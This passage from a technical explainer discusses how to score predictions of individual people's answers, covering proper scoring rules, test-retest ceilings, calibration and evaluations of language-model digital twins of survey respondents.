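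Because the sample is small, a perfect forecast's distance is above zero, and a different forecast can have a lower expected distance. The expected absolute difference is lowest at the median of the observed share, which may differ from the true probability. This matters most for rare answers. If someone gives an answer 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that it won't appear in five attempts, so the median share is zero and the best forecast for that answer on a yes-or-no question is 0%. The same is true of any answer with a probability below about 13%.

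The earth mover's distance has the same problem at each step of an ordered scale. If the person's true probabilities are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, the best forecast when scored against five answers is 0%, 20%, 60% and 20%. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, when the true probability is 70%, the best forecast is 82% with one answer, 76% with two and 71% with ten.

Squared differences avoid this shift. If *s* is the observed share of an answer among *k* independent answers,

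expected Σ(*p* − *s*)² = Σ(*p* − *q*)² + (1 − Σ*q*²)/*k*.

In the example, the last term gives even a perfect forecast an apparent error of 0.21 with two answers and 0.042 with ten. The term is the same for every forecast, so forecasting the true probabilities is always best on average. With *k* = 1, the formula again gives the expected Brier score.

Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, prove more generally that any distance derived from a proper scoring rule favours the truth at every sample size. Such distances include the squared distance, its cumulative version for ordered scales, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence that matches the log score. The earth mover's distance is sure to favour the truth only as the sample grows without limit. In one of their examples, where the truth was a uniform distribution, forecasts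 concentrated on a few evenly spaced values did better than the truth in samples of up to 25. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend distances that favour the truth at every sample size, since it can be hard to know whether a sample is large enough for the others to do so.

The problem also affects training. In an experiment from *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017), a model that minimised the earth mover's distance to one sampled outcome at a time put most of its probability on a single value. Even when measured by the earth mover's distance, it ended up further from the true distribution than a model fitted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A model that minimised the squared cumulative distance came close to the best achievable result.

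### The metrics of a recent competition

Learning with Disagreements is a competition for models that predict how people will disagree about a text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, to which 15 teams submitted predictions. The texts came from four datasets in which annotators had judged whether replies were ironic or sarcastic, whether two questions meant the same thing, and whether one statement followed from another. One task was to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, and the other was to predict each annotator's label.

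| What the model predicted | Type of label | Metric | Is it proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of annotators | Unordered | Manhattan distance (twice total variation) | Only as the number of annotators grows |
| Shares of annotators | Ordered scale | Earth mover's distance | Only as the number of annotators grows |
| One annotator's label | Unordered | Error rate (1 minus accuracy) | Yes, but not strictly |
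| One annotator's rating | Ordered scale | Absolute difference, divided by the range of the scale | Yes, but not strictly |

The error rate is lowest on average when the model predicts the annotator's most likely label, and the absolute difference is lowest on average when it predicts the median rating. Neither measure rewards reporting how uncertain the annotator is.

Earlier editions used cross-entropy, which is the average log score over the annotators' labels and is strictly proper. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it because a 2024 study by Giulia Rizzi and colleagues found that it has several counterintuitive properties, at least for yes-or-no labels, and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances are more suitable. It can seem odd that the cross-entropy of a perfect match isn't zero. If 70% of annotators choose a label and the model predicts exactly 70%, the cross-entropy is 0.61. The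 organisers value that a perfect match scores zero on all the new metrics. They could have achieved this and kept a proper score by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence or by squaring the differences.

Most texts had only about four to six annotators, so the small-sample problems matter. Suppose 70% of the population would call a reply ironic, and five random people label it. A model that predicts exactly 70% has an expected Manhattan distance of 0.35 from their labels. On the irony dataset, the best team averaged 0.42, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that made the same prediction for every text. These averages aren't directly comparable with 0.35, because many texts probably divide people less evenly than 70/30, but some of the winning team's 0.42 must come from the small number of annotators.

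One of the two teams that tied for first place on that dataset had trained its model on absolute differences to match the metric. Teams commonly train for the metric, which is harmless when the metric is proper. This one is not, so training for it would tend to lead a model to predict 0% for any view held by fewer than about one person in eight, even though the competition exists to encourage models that recognise disagreement.

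The organisers say the new distances gave intuitive and robust evaluations, but they think evaluation on ordered scales needs more work. On these scales, the squared cumulative distance would keep what they like about the earth mover's distance, including the smaller penalty for near misses, and it is proper with any number of annotators.

The shares in this competition describe disagreement between people, so a model could predict them perfectly even if it could not predict how much any one annotator's answers vary. The task of predicting individual annotators' labels is closer to predicting one person's moral view, but it still scores each prediction against a single recorded label.

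## What one or two answers per person can reveal

Researchers who question people twice often report a model's normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / test-retest agreement.

Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, although 1 is commonly treated as the maximum on the assumption that no model could predict people better than they predict themselves. For the kind lie, always predicting "wrong" matches 70% of the person's answers, while their own retest matches 58%, so the prediction's normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.58 = 1.21.

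That is about as high as the figure can go on a question with two answers. A forecaster who knows how often a person gives each answer gets 1 for someone who never varies (1 / 1) and for someone who gives each answer half the time (0.5 / 0.5). In between, the figure peaks at 1.21 for a person who gives their usual answer 71% of the time. A model that varied its answers in the same proportions as the person would also get 1. That makes 1 a sensible target for a simulation meant to behave like the person, though a forecaster can score higher.

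### Agreement and the best possible accuracy

Agreement actually limits the best accuracy from below. Suppose a person gives each answer with probability *q*, and their most likely answer has probability *m*. Two independent answers match with probability Σ*q*². No *q* is larger than *m*, so Σ*q*² can't exceed *m*Σ*q*, which is just *m*. It also can't be smaller than *m*², because *m*² is one of the terms in the sum. The same limits hold after averaging over people and questions:

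agreement ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ √agreement.

For example, the 79.5% agreement that Park and colleagues measured would allow a best accuracy anywhere from 79.5% to 89%.

With only two possible answers, the upper limit is slightly lower, at (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. This follows from a result that Cover and Hart proved about programs that copy the answer from the most similar past case. If *R* is the lowest possible error rate, copying has an error rate of at most 2*R*(1 − *R*) once there is enough data. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two more proofs. Using a person's first answer to predict their second is also copying, so if that prediction is wrong 18% of the time, *R* must be at least 10%.

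The way the variation is spread determines where the best accuracy falls between the limits. Suppose that everybody in one population gives their usual answer 90% of the time. In another, 64% of answers are fixed and 36% are coin tosses. In both populations, "wrong" and "not wrong" are equally common.

| | Everyone varies a little | Some toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest agreement | 82% | 82% |
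| Best possible accuracy | 90% | 82% |
| Normalised accuracy of a perfect forecaster | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Lowest expected Brier score | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest expected log score | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| People who give the same answer three times out of three | 73% | 73% |
| People who give each answer twice in four attempts | 4.9% | 13.5% |

A model with 82% accuracy has a normalised accuracy of 1.00 in both populations. No model could be more accurate in the population with the coin tossers, but in the other population this one makes nearly twice as many mistakes as necessary.

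A third answer from each person wouldn't help the researcher work out which population this is. Someone who says "wrong" with probability *q* gives two matching answers with probability 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*) and three with probability 1 − 3*q*(1 − *q*), so the average of the first probability across people determines the average of the second. A fourth answer would help, because people who toss coins split their answers two and two much more often.

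### What two answers do determine

Two answers are enough to find the lowest expected Brier score. For one person it is 1 − Σ*q*², as the previous section showed, so averaging over people gives

lowest expected Brier score = 1 − agreement.

A researcher can therefore separate the model's error from the people's variation by subtracting the lowest possible score from the model's actual score. The difference is the average of Σ(*p* − *q*)², the squared distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. If a model's Brier score averages 0.30 in either population, the people's variation accounts for 0.18 and the model's error for 0.12. On a two-answer question, the 0.12 includes the same squared gap twice, once for each answer, so the forecasts are typically off by √0.06, or about 24 percentage points.

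The calculation needs many pairs of answers, because one person's two answers to a single question are very little evidence about the person or the model. If a person's true rate of matching answers were 82%, the estimate from a survey of 150 questions would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to compare a steady person with an erratic one, although it doesn't show which of their answers are unsteady.

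On an ordered scale, two answers also determine the lowest expected RPS. Take the boundary between two neighbouring answers, and let *Q* be the probability that the person answers below it. Two independent answers fall on opposite sides of this boundary with probability 2*Q*(1 − *Q*). The distance between the answers is the number of boundaries that separate them, so it averages Σ2*Q*(1 − *Q*). The lowest expected RPS is Σ*Q*(1 − *Q*), which gives

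lowest expected RPS = ½ × average shift between the two answers.

The log score has no such shortcut. In the table, the population with the coin tossers has a lower best possible accuracy but a better best possible log score, even though pairs of answers from the two populations look identical. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a researcher with *k* independent answers per case can estimate the first *k* moments of the true probabilities (their average, the average of their squares, and so on). The Brier score needs only the first two moments, while other scores may need more.

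### When the answers are not independent

These results assume that the two answers are independent draws from the same distribution, that the person doesn't remember the first answer, and that their view hasn't changed. Real retests break all three assumptions to some extent, and the errors don't all go in the same direction.

Agreement is too high when people remember their first answer and repeat it. If the person in the kind lie example does this half the time and answers afresh the other half, their agreement rises from 58% to 79%. The lowest expected Brier score then appears to be 0.21 instead of 0.42, so a perfect forecaster would seem to have a large error. The forecaster's normalised accuracy would fall from 1.21 to 0.89.

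When people really change their minds between two surveys, the agreement between their answers understates how predictable each survey is. Suppose everyone has a firm view, but 10% of people switch sides permanently between the surveys. Agreement is then 90%, which implies that no forecaster can get a Brier score below 0.10. But a forecaster who knew everyone's original view would get a Brier score of 0 on the first survey and a normalised accuracy of 1.11.

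The two answers can also share a context that makes them more alike. In an earlier example, a person always said "wrong" after a question about honesty, but only 40% of the time after one about kindness. Their answers agree 58% of the time if a researcher picks the preceding question at random on each occasion, but 76% of the time if it stays the same. The first figure is the right limit for a forecaster who doesn't know the preceding question, and the second is right for one who does, so the retest has to vary whatever the forecaster doesn't know.

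Answering a question may even change the person. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid imagines a student called Karl whose confidence grows with each exam he passes and shrinks with each one he fails. Dawid represents this with an urn that starts with one red and one green ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or green, but the second matches it two times in three.

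Suppose answers about the kind lie work like the urn, with each "wrong" making another "wrong" more likely. Everybody starts with a 50% chance of answering "wrong", so no forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.50 on the first answer, but the retest would suggest a limit of 0.33. Asking more often wouldn't expose the error, because the urn gives exactly the same patterns of answers as a population with fixed probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researcher would mistake differences created by the questionnaire for stable differences that people already had.

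### Ceilings for correlations

Researchers who use rating scales often report the correlation between predictions and answers, and divide it by the correlation between test and retest. This overcorrects too. In classical test theory, if a model predicted everyone's true score exactly, its correlation with the answers would be

standard deviation of true scores / standard deviation of answers = √reliability.

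If nobody changes, the test-retest correlation equals the reliability. A perfect model's correlation with the answers would be the square root of the reliability, which is higher because the model's predictions contain no error, while both sets of answers do. For the sacrificial dilemmas that people judged a week apart, the average retest correlation of 0.66 implies a ceiling of about 0.81. The relative gap between the two grows as reliability falls. In the earlier example, where half of people say "wrong" with probability 0.7 and the rest with probability 0.3, the reliability was only 0.16. A perfect forecast would have a correlation of 0.40 with the answers, and dividing that by the reliability would give a "normalised" correlation of 2.5.

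*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in research that compares models with brain recordings. It cites a 2025 paper by van Bree and colleagues, which found that researchers often mistake reliability for the highest possible correlation, when it is actually the highest possible *R*², the share of variance that a model explains.

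The mistake also appears in *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict people's emotional reactions to images. It splits the raters into two halves, correlates their average ratings, and treats that correlation as the highest score any model could reach. On one dataset the correlation averages 0.93. By the formula for averaging several questions, the average ratings from all the raters have a reliability of 0.96, so the ceiling is actually 0.98. A model that seemed to reach 98% of the ceiling would really be at about 93%. The difference is small because the ratings are averaged over many people, and it would be much larger for one person's answer to one question.

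In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of automated scoring for second-language speech, two trained raters' scores correlate at about 0.4 on average, and one rater's scores correlate with the average of all 80 raters at about 0.6. A model that correlates with that average above 0.6 does better than a typical human rater, but it can still fall well short of the theoretical ceiling of 0.99. These figures measure agreement between raters, but a retest is a similar benchmark because it measures how well one noisy human answer predicts another.

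If the model's own outputs also vary, the ceiling is lower still. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) puts it at about √(human reliability × model reliability). If a digital twin is exactly as noisy as the person, the ceiling equals the person's retest correlation. Averaging several of the twin's replies would raise the ceiling.

Maier and colleagues found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling in various settings, such as when the underlying response changes from one repetition to the next. In a moral survey, real changes of mind between waves would also lower the estimated ceiling and make the models look better than they are.

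### Calibration across people

Suppose a model gives everyone a 50% chance of saying that the kind lie is wrong, and half of them say so. The model is perfectly calibrated. Each person might waver and say "wrong" half the time. Or half of them might always say "wrong" and the other half never, in which case the forecast is badly wrong about every person. If each person answers only once, the two situations produce the same data.

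*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives an example about the weather. Rain might have a probability of one half every day, or God might have chosen at random, before the start of time, which half of the days would be rainy. We could not tell from any record of the weather which is true.

The usual way to separate calibration from knowledge about individuals is a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. It groups the answers by the forecast they received:

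Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and the share of people in its group who say "wrong". (Murphy called this term "reliability", but it is unrelated to the reliability of survey answers.) Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, so it is higher when a model is better at telling people apart. Uncertainty is *o*(1 − *o*), where *o* is the overall share. Murphy's terms count only one of the two possible answers, so they must be doubled to match the Brier score used here.

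For the population in which everyone gives their usual answer 90% of the time, three forecasters would get these scores:

| Forecast of "wrong" | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 10%, depending on the person | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 100% or 0%, depending on the person | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

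*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) shows that each term is a difference between average scores. The calibration error is how much the score would improve if we replaced every forecast with the share observed in its group. Resolution is how much better these corrected forecasts score than forecasting the overall share for everyone. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that every strictly proper score has such a decomposition, including the log score and the RPS.

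Siegert argues that the overall share is often too easy a benchmark. For forecasts of European summer temperatures, using the previous year's temperature as the benchmark instead of the long-run average cut the resolution almost in half. In a moral survey, a model might predict much better than the population average but add little to a forecast based on the person's earlier answer.

The groups also have to be large. If every forecast is slightly different from the others, each group contains one person, and the "corrected" forecast is just that person's answer. The calculation would then attribute the entire Brier score to poor calibration. Researchers avoid this by grouping similar forecasts or fitting a smooth curve.

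### Stricter tests that use one answer

Resolution measures how much a model has learned about differences between people, but not how much there was to learn. One way to look for what it missed is to test calibration within subsets of the forecasts. In Dawid's example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, but not on the odd days alone. For the kind lie, a researcher could check calibration separately among religious people, or among those who condemned a different lie.

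Dawid showed that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass every test that this information allows, their forecasts must eventually become almost identical. This result identifies each person's probability given the available information, which need not be their true probability. If the information is a risk score with nine categories, for example, the right forecast for a person is the rate in their category. Adding detail gives a different rate and leaves fewer similar people to calculate it from. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) calls it a fallacy to treat a group's rate as relevant to a person merely because they belong to the group, since everyone belongs to many groups with different rates.

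Roth and colleagues offer a procedure for reconciling two models that disagree. Suppose one model gives each person in a large group a 70% chance of saying "wrong" and another gives them 40%. If 68% of the group say "wrong", the second model is mistaken. Raising its forecasts for the group by 28 percentage points corrects the average and reduces its squared error. Repeating this with other groups makes the two models agree about almost everyone, and it doesn't take many rounds because each one improves a model's accuracy. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) summarises the philosophical point by describing individual probabilities as unknowable but falsifiable.

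The procedure guarantees that the models agree, but not that their predictions are correct. Two models that both predict 50% for everyone already agree, even if half of the people always answer "wrong". The procedure also doesn't guarantee agreement about any particular person. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who may belong to the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree. They suggest devoting more time and human judgement to these cases, which is feasible because there are few of them.

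### What the second answer adds

Roth and colleagues are mainly concerned with events that happen only once, such as whether Alice dies within the next year. A researcher can ask a moral question again, and the pairs of answers then separate cases that single answers can't. Among people who all received a 50% forecast, we would expect these results:

| | "Wrong" twice | One of each | "Not wrong" twice |
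|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says "wrong" half the time | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half say "wrong" 90% of the time, half 10% | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Half always say "wrong", half never do | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The variance of the true probabilities is the share of people who say "wrong" both times they are asked, minus the square of the share who say it when asked once. In the middle row this is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, so the 50% forecast is typically off by √0.16, or 40 percentage points, for each person.

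*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses this to train models. The model predicts two independent answers and is given the first before it predicts the second. The first answer helps only if the model hasn't already learned the true probabilities. In the middle row, a first answer of "wrong" should raise the forecast that the second will also be "wrong" from 50% to 82%. The larger the change, the more the model had left to learn.

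Two answers can measure one person's variation only if both come from that person. Johnson and colleagues tested their method on images that many different people had labelled, and Ahdritz and colleagues suggest getting a second doctor's opinion on an X-ray. Such pairs show whether people disagree about an image, but not whether any one person's answers vary.

Pairs also let us calculate the highest possible resolution, which is missing from Murphy's decomposition. It is the uncertainty minus the lowest possible Brier score, or 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32 in the middle row. For the model that predicts 50% for everyone, 0.18 of its score of 0.50 comes from variation within people, and the other 0.32 comes from stable differences between people that it missed. If each person had a 50% chance of saying "wrong", all 0.50 would come from variation within people, and the model would have predicted each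 person's probability exactly.

A model can also forecast how much people differ. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts the average probability of answering "wrong" among people it can't tell apart, and the variance of that probability across them. With two answers per person, we can check whether the share who say "wrong" matches the average and whether the share who say it twice matches the average squared plus the variance. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the model's outputs so they can pool evidence from similar forecasts. The error in their estimate then roughly halves each time the number of answer pairs quadruples, and they prove that no method could do much better.

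### Calibration against the most common answer

Some researchers collect many answers to a question and then keep only the most common one. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows how this distorts measurements of calibration. The researchers used a dataset in which 100 people judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. They built an artificial forecaster that knew exactly what share of people had chosen each label.

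They scored this forecaster with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The label the forecaster rated most likely was always the majority's, so its accuracy was 100%. Its confidence was lower because people disagreed, which gave it a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model from 2019, had a lower (better) error of 0.14, even though it got the majority label wrong a quarter of the time.

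The same thing would happen with one person. If a researcher asks about the kind lie ten times and records only the usual answer, "wrong", a correct forecast of a 70% chance of "wrong" will look underconfident by 30 percentage points.

Adjusting a model to lower its calibration error can do little to bring its forecasts closer to people's actual answers. Baan and colleagues applied a common correction called temperature scaling to RoBERTa, which raises or lowers the confidence of all a model's forecasts. RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance between its forecasts and people's answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After the correction, fewer of its forecasts were almost exactly right.

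Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the forecast with the full distribution of answers to each item, using total variation, the difference in entropy, or the difference in how the labels are ranked. They call total variation a proper scoring rule, but the previous section showed that it reliably gives the true distribution the best score only when there are many answers, such as the 100 per item in their study. The Brier score would be safer with one or two answers per person.

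### Removing the noise before scoring

A different approach is to estimate what people would usually answer and score the model against that. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a method for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where annotators disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. They define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item repeatedly, paying attention and not remembering their earlier labels. The method has four steps:

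1. Estimate how often people depart from their primary label. If a person's two answers differ with probability *r*, the departure rate is *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.
2. Correct the share of annotators who chose each label. With two labels, a share of *p* becomes (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*), or zero if that is negative.
3. Draw a new set of labels for each item from the corrected shares.
4. Score the model against the new labels with any standard metric.

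Suppose six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic. Among comments with about this much disagreement, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time when shown the same comment again, which gives a departure rate of 17.6%. The corrected share is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. The correction always moves the shares further from 50%, because random departures make people look more evenly divided than they are.

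Gordon and colleagues report that applying the method to a well-known toxicity dataset lowers ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, but these scores come from different models. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The 0.95 is the ordinary score of the best published model, and the 0.73 is the corrected score of an artificial model that always predicts the majority label. The score of a real classifier they tested fell by a similar amount, from 0.973 to 0.726.

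These scores fell because Gordon and colleagues compared the predictions with each individual's label instead of the majority's, not because they removed noise. The artificial model scored only 0.70 against the raw individual labels, and correcting for noise raised this to 0.73. On a task about the credibility of news articles, the correction raised accuracy from 49% to 63%.

The method makes the same assumptions as other retest calculations. It also assumes that everyone who labels similar items is equally likely to depart from their primary label. In the population with the coin tossers, where *r* is 0.18, the formula for *f* gives a departure rate of 10%, but the real rate is 18%. Gordon and colleagues accept that the correction may not reduce noise when people's rates differ. When there are more than two labels, the formula also assumes that departures are spread evenly among the other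 labels. For datasets without repeated labels, they estimate *f* from how well a recommendation algorithm predicts each annotator's answers. On the toxicity data this gave 16%, compared with 12% from retests.

To check the method, Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, and took the most frequent label as the primary one. Starting from a single label per annotator, the correction moved the measured accuracy 27% of the way towards the figure based on primary labels, and the ROC AUC 36% of the way. The primary labels were an imperfect target because three labels can understate how much a person's answers vary. Someone who answers by tossing a coin would appear to depart from their usual answer only 25% of the time on average, rather than 50%.

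The same algebra can correct a model's accuracy on individuals. If people depart from their usual answer at a rate of *f*, and the departures are unrelated to the model's predictions, then

accuracy against usual answers = (recorded accuracy − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*).

With *f* at 10%, a recorded accuracy of 78% becomes 85%, and 90% becomes 100%. Unlike normalised accuracy, this correction gives a perfect forecaster a score of exactly 100% in the population where everyone varies a little. In the population with the coin tossers, the perfect forecaster's 82% becomes only 90%, because the coin tossers have no usual answers to predict.

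Later methods, such as those of Baan, Johnson and Ahdritz and their colleagues, keep the variation and measure it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge a reason to do so: when a fact-checker labels the same article differently on two occasions, the cause is probably not a mistake. The fact-checker may have focused on different parts of the article, and might to some extent accept either label. Gordon and colleagues' method still gives a model no credit for predicting the less frequent label. If someone is torn about the kind lie, the method would replace a 70–30 split with "wrong" and give full marks to a model that was certain of that answer.

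## Language models scored on matching a person's answers

Researchers who test whether language models can predict individuals usually collect one prediction and one recorded answer per question, then count the matches. In the best-known test, Park and colleagues had 1,052 Americans take the same survey twice. Before the first survey, each participant talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours about their life and their views on social issues. The researchers gave a language model some of this material and asked it to imitate the person on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. They withheld the person's answers to those questions and left out 27 other questions that overlapped with the interview.

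### From 0.85 to 69%

In the 2024 version of the study, simulations that used the interviews matched 68.85% of people's answers, while people repeated 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. The study became known for the ratio of these figures, a normalised accuracy of 0.85. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a later version with figures of 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 for interviews and surveys together, and 0.74 for demographic facts alone.

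The version of November 2026 leads with unadjusted accuracy and sets it beside simple benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest agreement | Progress from the most common answer to the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Language model given demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
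| Decision trees given demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% | 0.91 | 66% |
| Language model given the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Fine-tuned language model given the interview and surveys | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Someone who knows nothing about the individuals can score 0.75 by giving everyone the most common answer. The interviews help the model close only half the gap between that baseline and the retest. A score of 1 isn't the maximum, for the reasons in the previous section. The model's 0.85 doesn't mean that it gets 85% of the answers right, or that it knows 85% of what there is to know about a person.

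Accuracy with interviews hardly changed between the versions, rising from 68.85% to 69.4% even though the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is rough because the retest agreement also differs. The main difference is that readers can now see how little the demographic simulations improve on a guess that ignores the individual, and how much the interviews and surveys improve on it.

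Interviews and surveys raised accuracy by 12.4 percentage points over demographics. A model fine-tuned on other participants' answers but given only demographics about the person reached just 62.2%, so this fine-tuning can't replace information about the individual. The decision trees did about as well as the language model with the interview and surveys, but they had been trained on other people's answers to the question they were predicting. The language model needed no such training, so researchers could also use it for a question that nobody has answered yet.

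Part of the gain comes from looking up answers in the interviews, which directly state the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and provide a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Richer information didn't improve predictions of choices in economic games played for real money. In those games, none of the prompted simulations was more than trivially better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The 72.8% also covers questions about work and family background, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts moral views in particular.

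Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people. They collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it, and the benchmarks they have added since then make their results look less impressive.

### Credit for near misses

An accuracy of about 70% can mean something quite different in another study. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe the Twin-2K-500 dataset, for which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions. The researchers built digital twins from most of the answers and had them predict the other 88, which came from classic experiments on judgement and a study of prices. On yes-or-no questions, a prediction is either right or wrong. On the others, it gets partial credit:

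accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − recorded answer| / range of possible answers.

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Park and colleagues would have counted this prediction as wrong on the General Social Survey.

Partial credit raises every score, including that of random guessing. If people's answers are spread evenly over the seven points, random guesses match them exactly only 14% of the time but score 62% accuracy by this formula, and answering 4 for everyone scores 71%. In the Twin-2K data, random guessing scores 59.2%, the twins 71.7% and the people's own retest 81.7%. The twins' accuracy is about 88% of the retest figure, but random guessing reaches 72% of it, so the twins are a little over halfway from random guessing to the retest.

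Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the same twins a harder test. They invited the original participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. They then compared twins that had all of a person's earlier answers with models that had less information:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
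|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, answering at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |

All the accuracies use the partial-credit formula. On a seven-point scale, 0.748 corresponds to missing by 1.5 points on average, and 0.734 to missing by 1.6. The difference between full data and demographics is not statistically significant. A model given no information about the person did nearly as well as the twins, so the top figure alone could overstate how well the twins represent individuals.

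Surprisingly, rich information added 12 points in one study and almost nothing in the other. The scoring explains some of this difference, since partial credit leaves less room above the simple benchmarks. The relevance of the information probably matters too. Park and colleagues predicted survey attitudes from other survey attitudes and from conversations about people's lives, whereas most of the information given to the Twin-2K twins comes from personality and ability tests. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that twins predicted personality nearly as well from a selection of closely related answers as from everything known about the person. To predict someone's view of a lie told out of kindness, a few of their other moral judgements would therefore probably help a twin more than hundreds of test answers.

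### Telling people apart

For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the people's answers across participants. These correlations, shown in the table, measure whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers, which accuracy does not measure. Full data raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 but left accuracy about the same.

The paper gives an example in which two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A twin with full data might predict 3 and 5. Both models miss by one point each time, so they are equally accurate, but only the twin puts the two people in the right order.

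Even so, 0.197 is a weak correlation. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best setting they found reached only 0.232.

Researchers also correlate predictions with answers across questions for one person at a time, which gives much higher figures. Suppose a model predicts that everyone will rate the wrongness of theft as 6, a kind lie as 3 and jaywalking as 1. Most people would put the three acts in this order, so the correlation for each of them would be high. But the predictions wouldn't show who thinks a kind lie is worse than other people do, because they are the same for everyone. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study used correlations within people, which helps explain why its figures were so much higher than Peng and colleagues' own.

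Zhang and Ma tested twins from six other models, using the Twin-2K data. Average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as for the original twins. Correlations within people were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Accuracy was also a poor guide to how human the twins' behaviour was. The model that reproduced the most effects from the original experiments, 11 out of 16, was less accurate than one that reproduced only 7.

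*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out that if a researcher shuffled the twins' answers at random among the people, the averages would stay the same, but no twin would represent its person any more. So a twin population can reproduce an average result perfectly without containing any information about individuals.

The twins in the Twin-2K data come close to this. In 12 experiments, the researchers checked whether people whose answers were unusually high for their experimental group had twins whose answers were too. The median correlation was 0.028. The twins reproduced the average effect of framing a choice as gains or losses, but the correlation for individuals was 0.003. The highest correlation was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. When a researcher adds predictions to a human sample, a correlation of ρ can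 reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², so even a correlation of 0.26 improves the estimate no more than adding about 7% more participants would.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality from text and similarly found that models can have a low average error by predicting close to what is typical of people. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only to a limited extent.

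### Answers that are too alike

The twins' answers also vary less than people's. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation on 154 of 164 outcomes. The full-data twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated. In the Twin-2K data, about 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a disease with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of their twins. About 45% of people supported more deportations of people in the country illegally, compared with 26% of twins.

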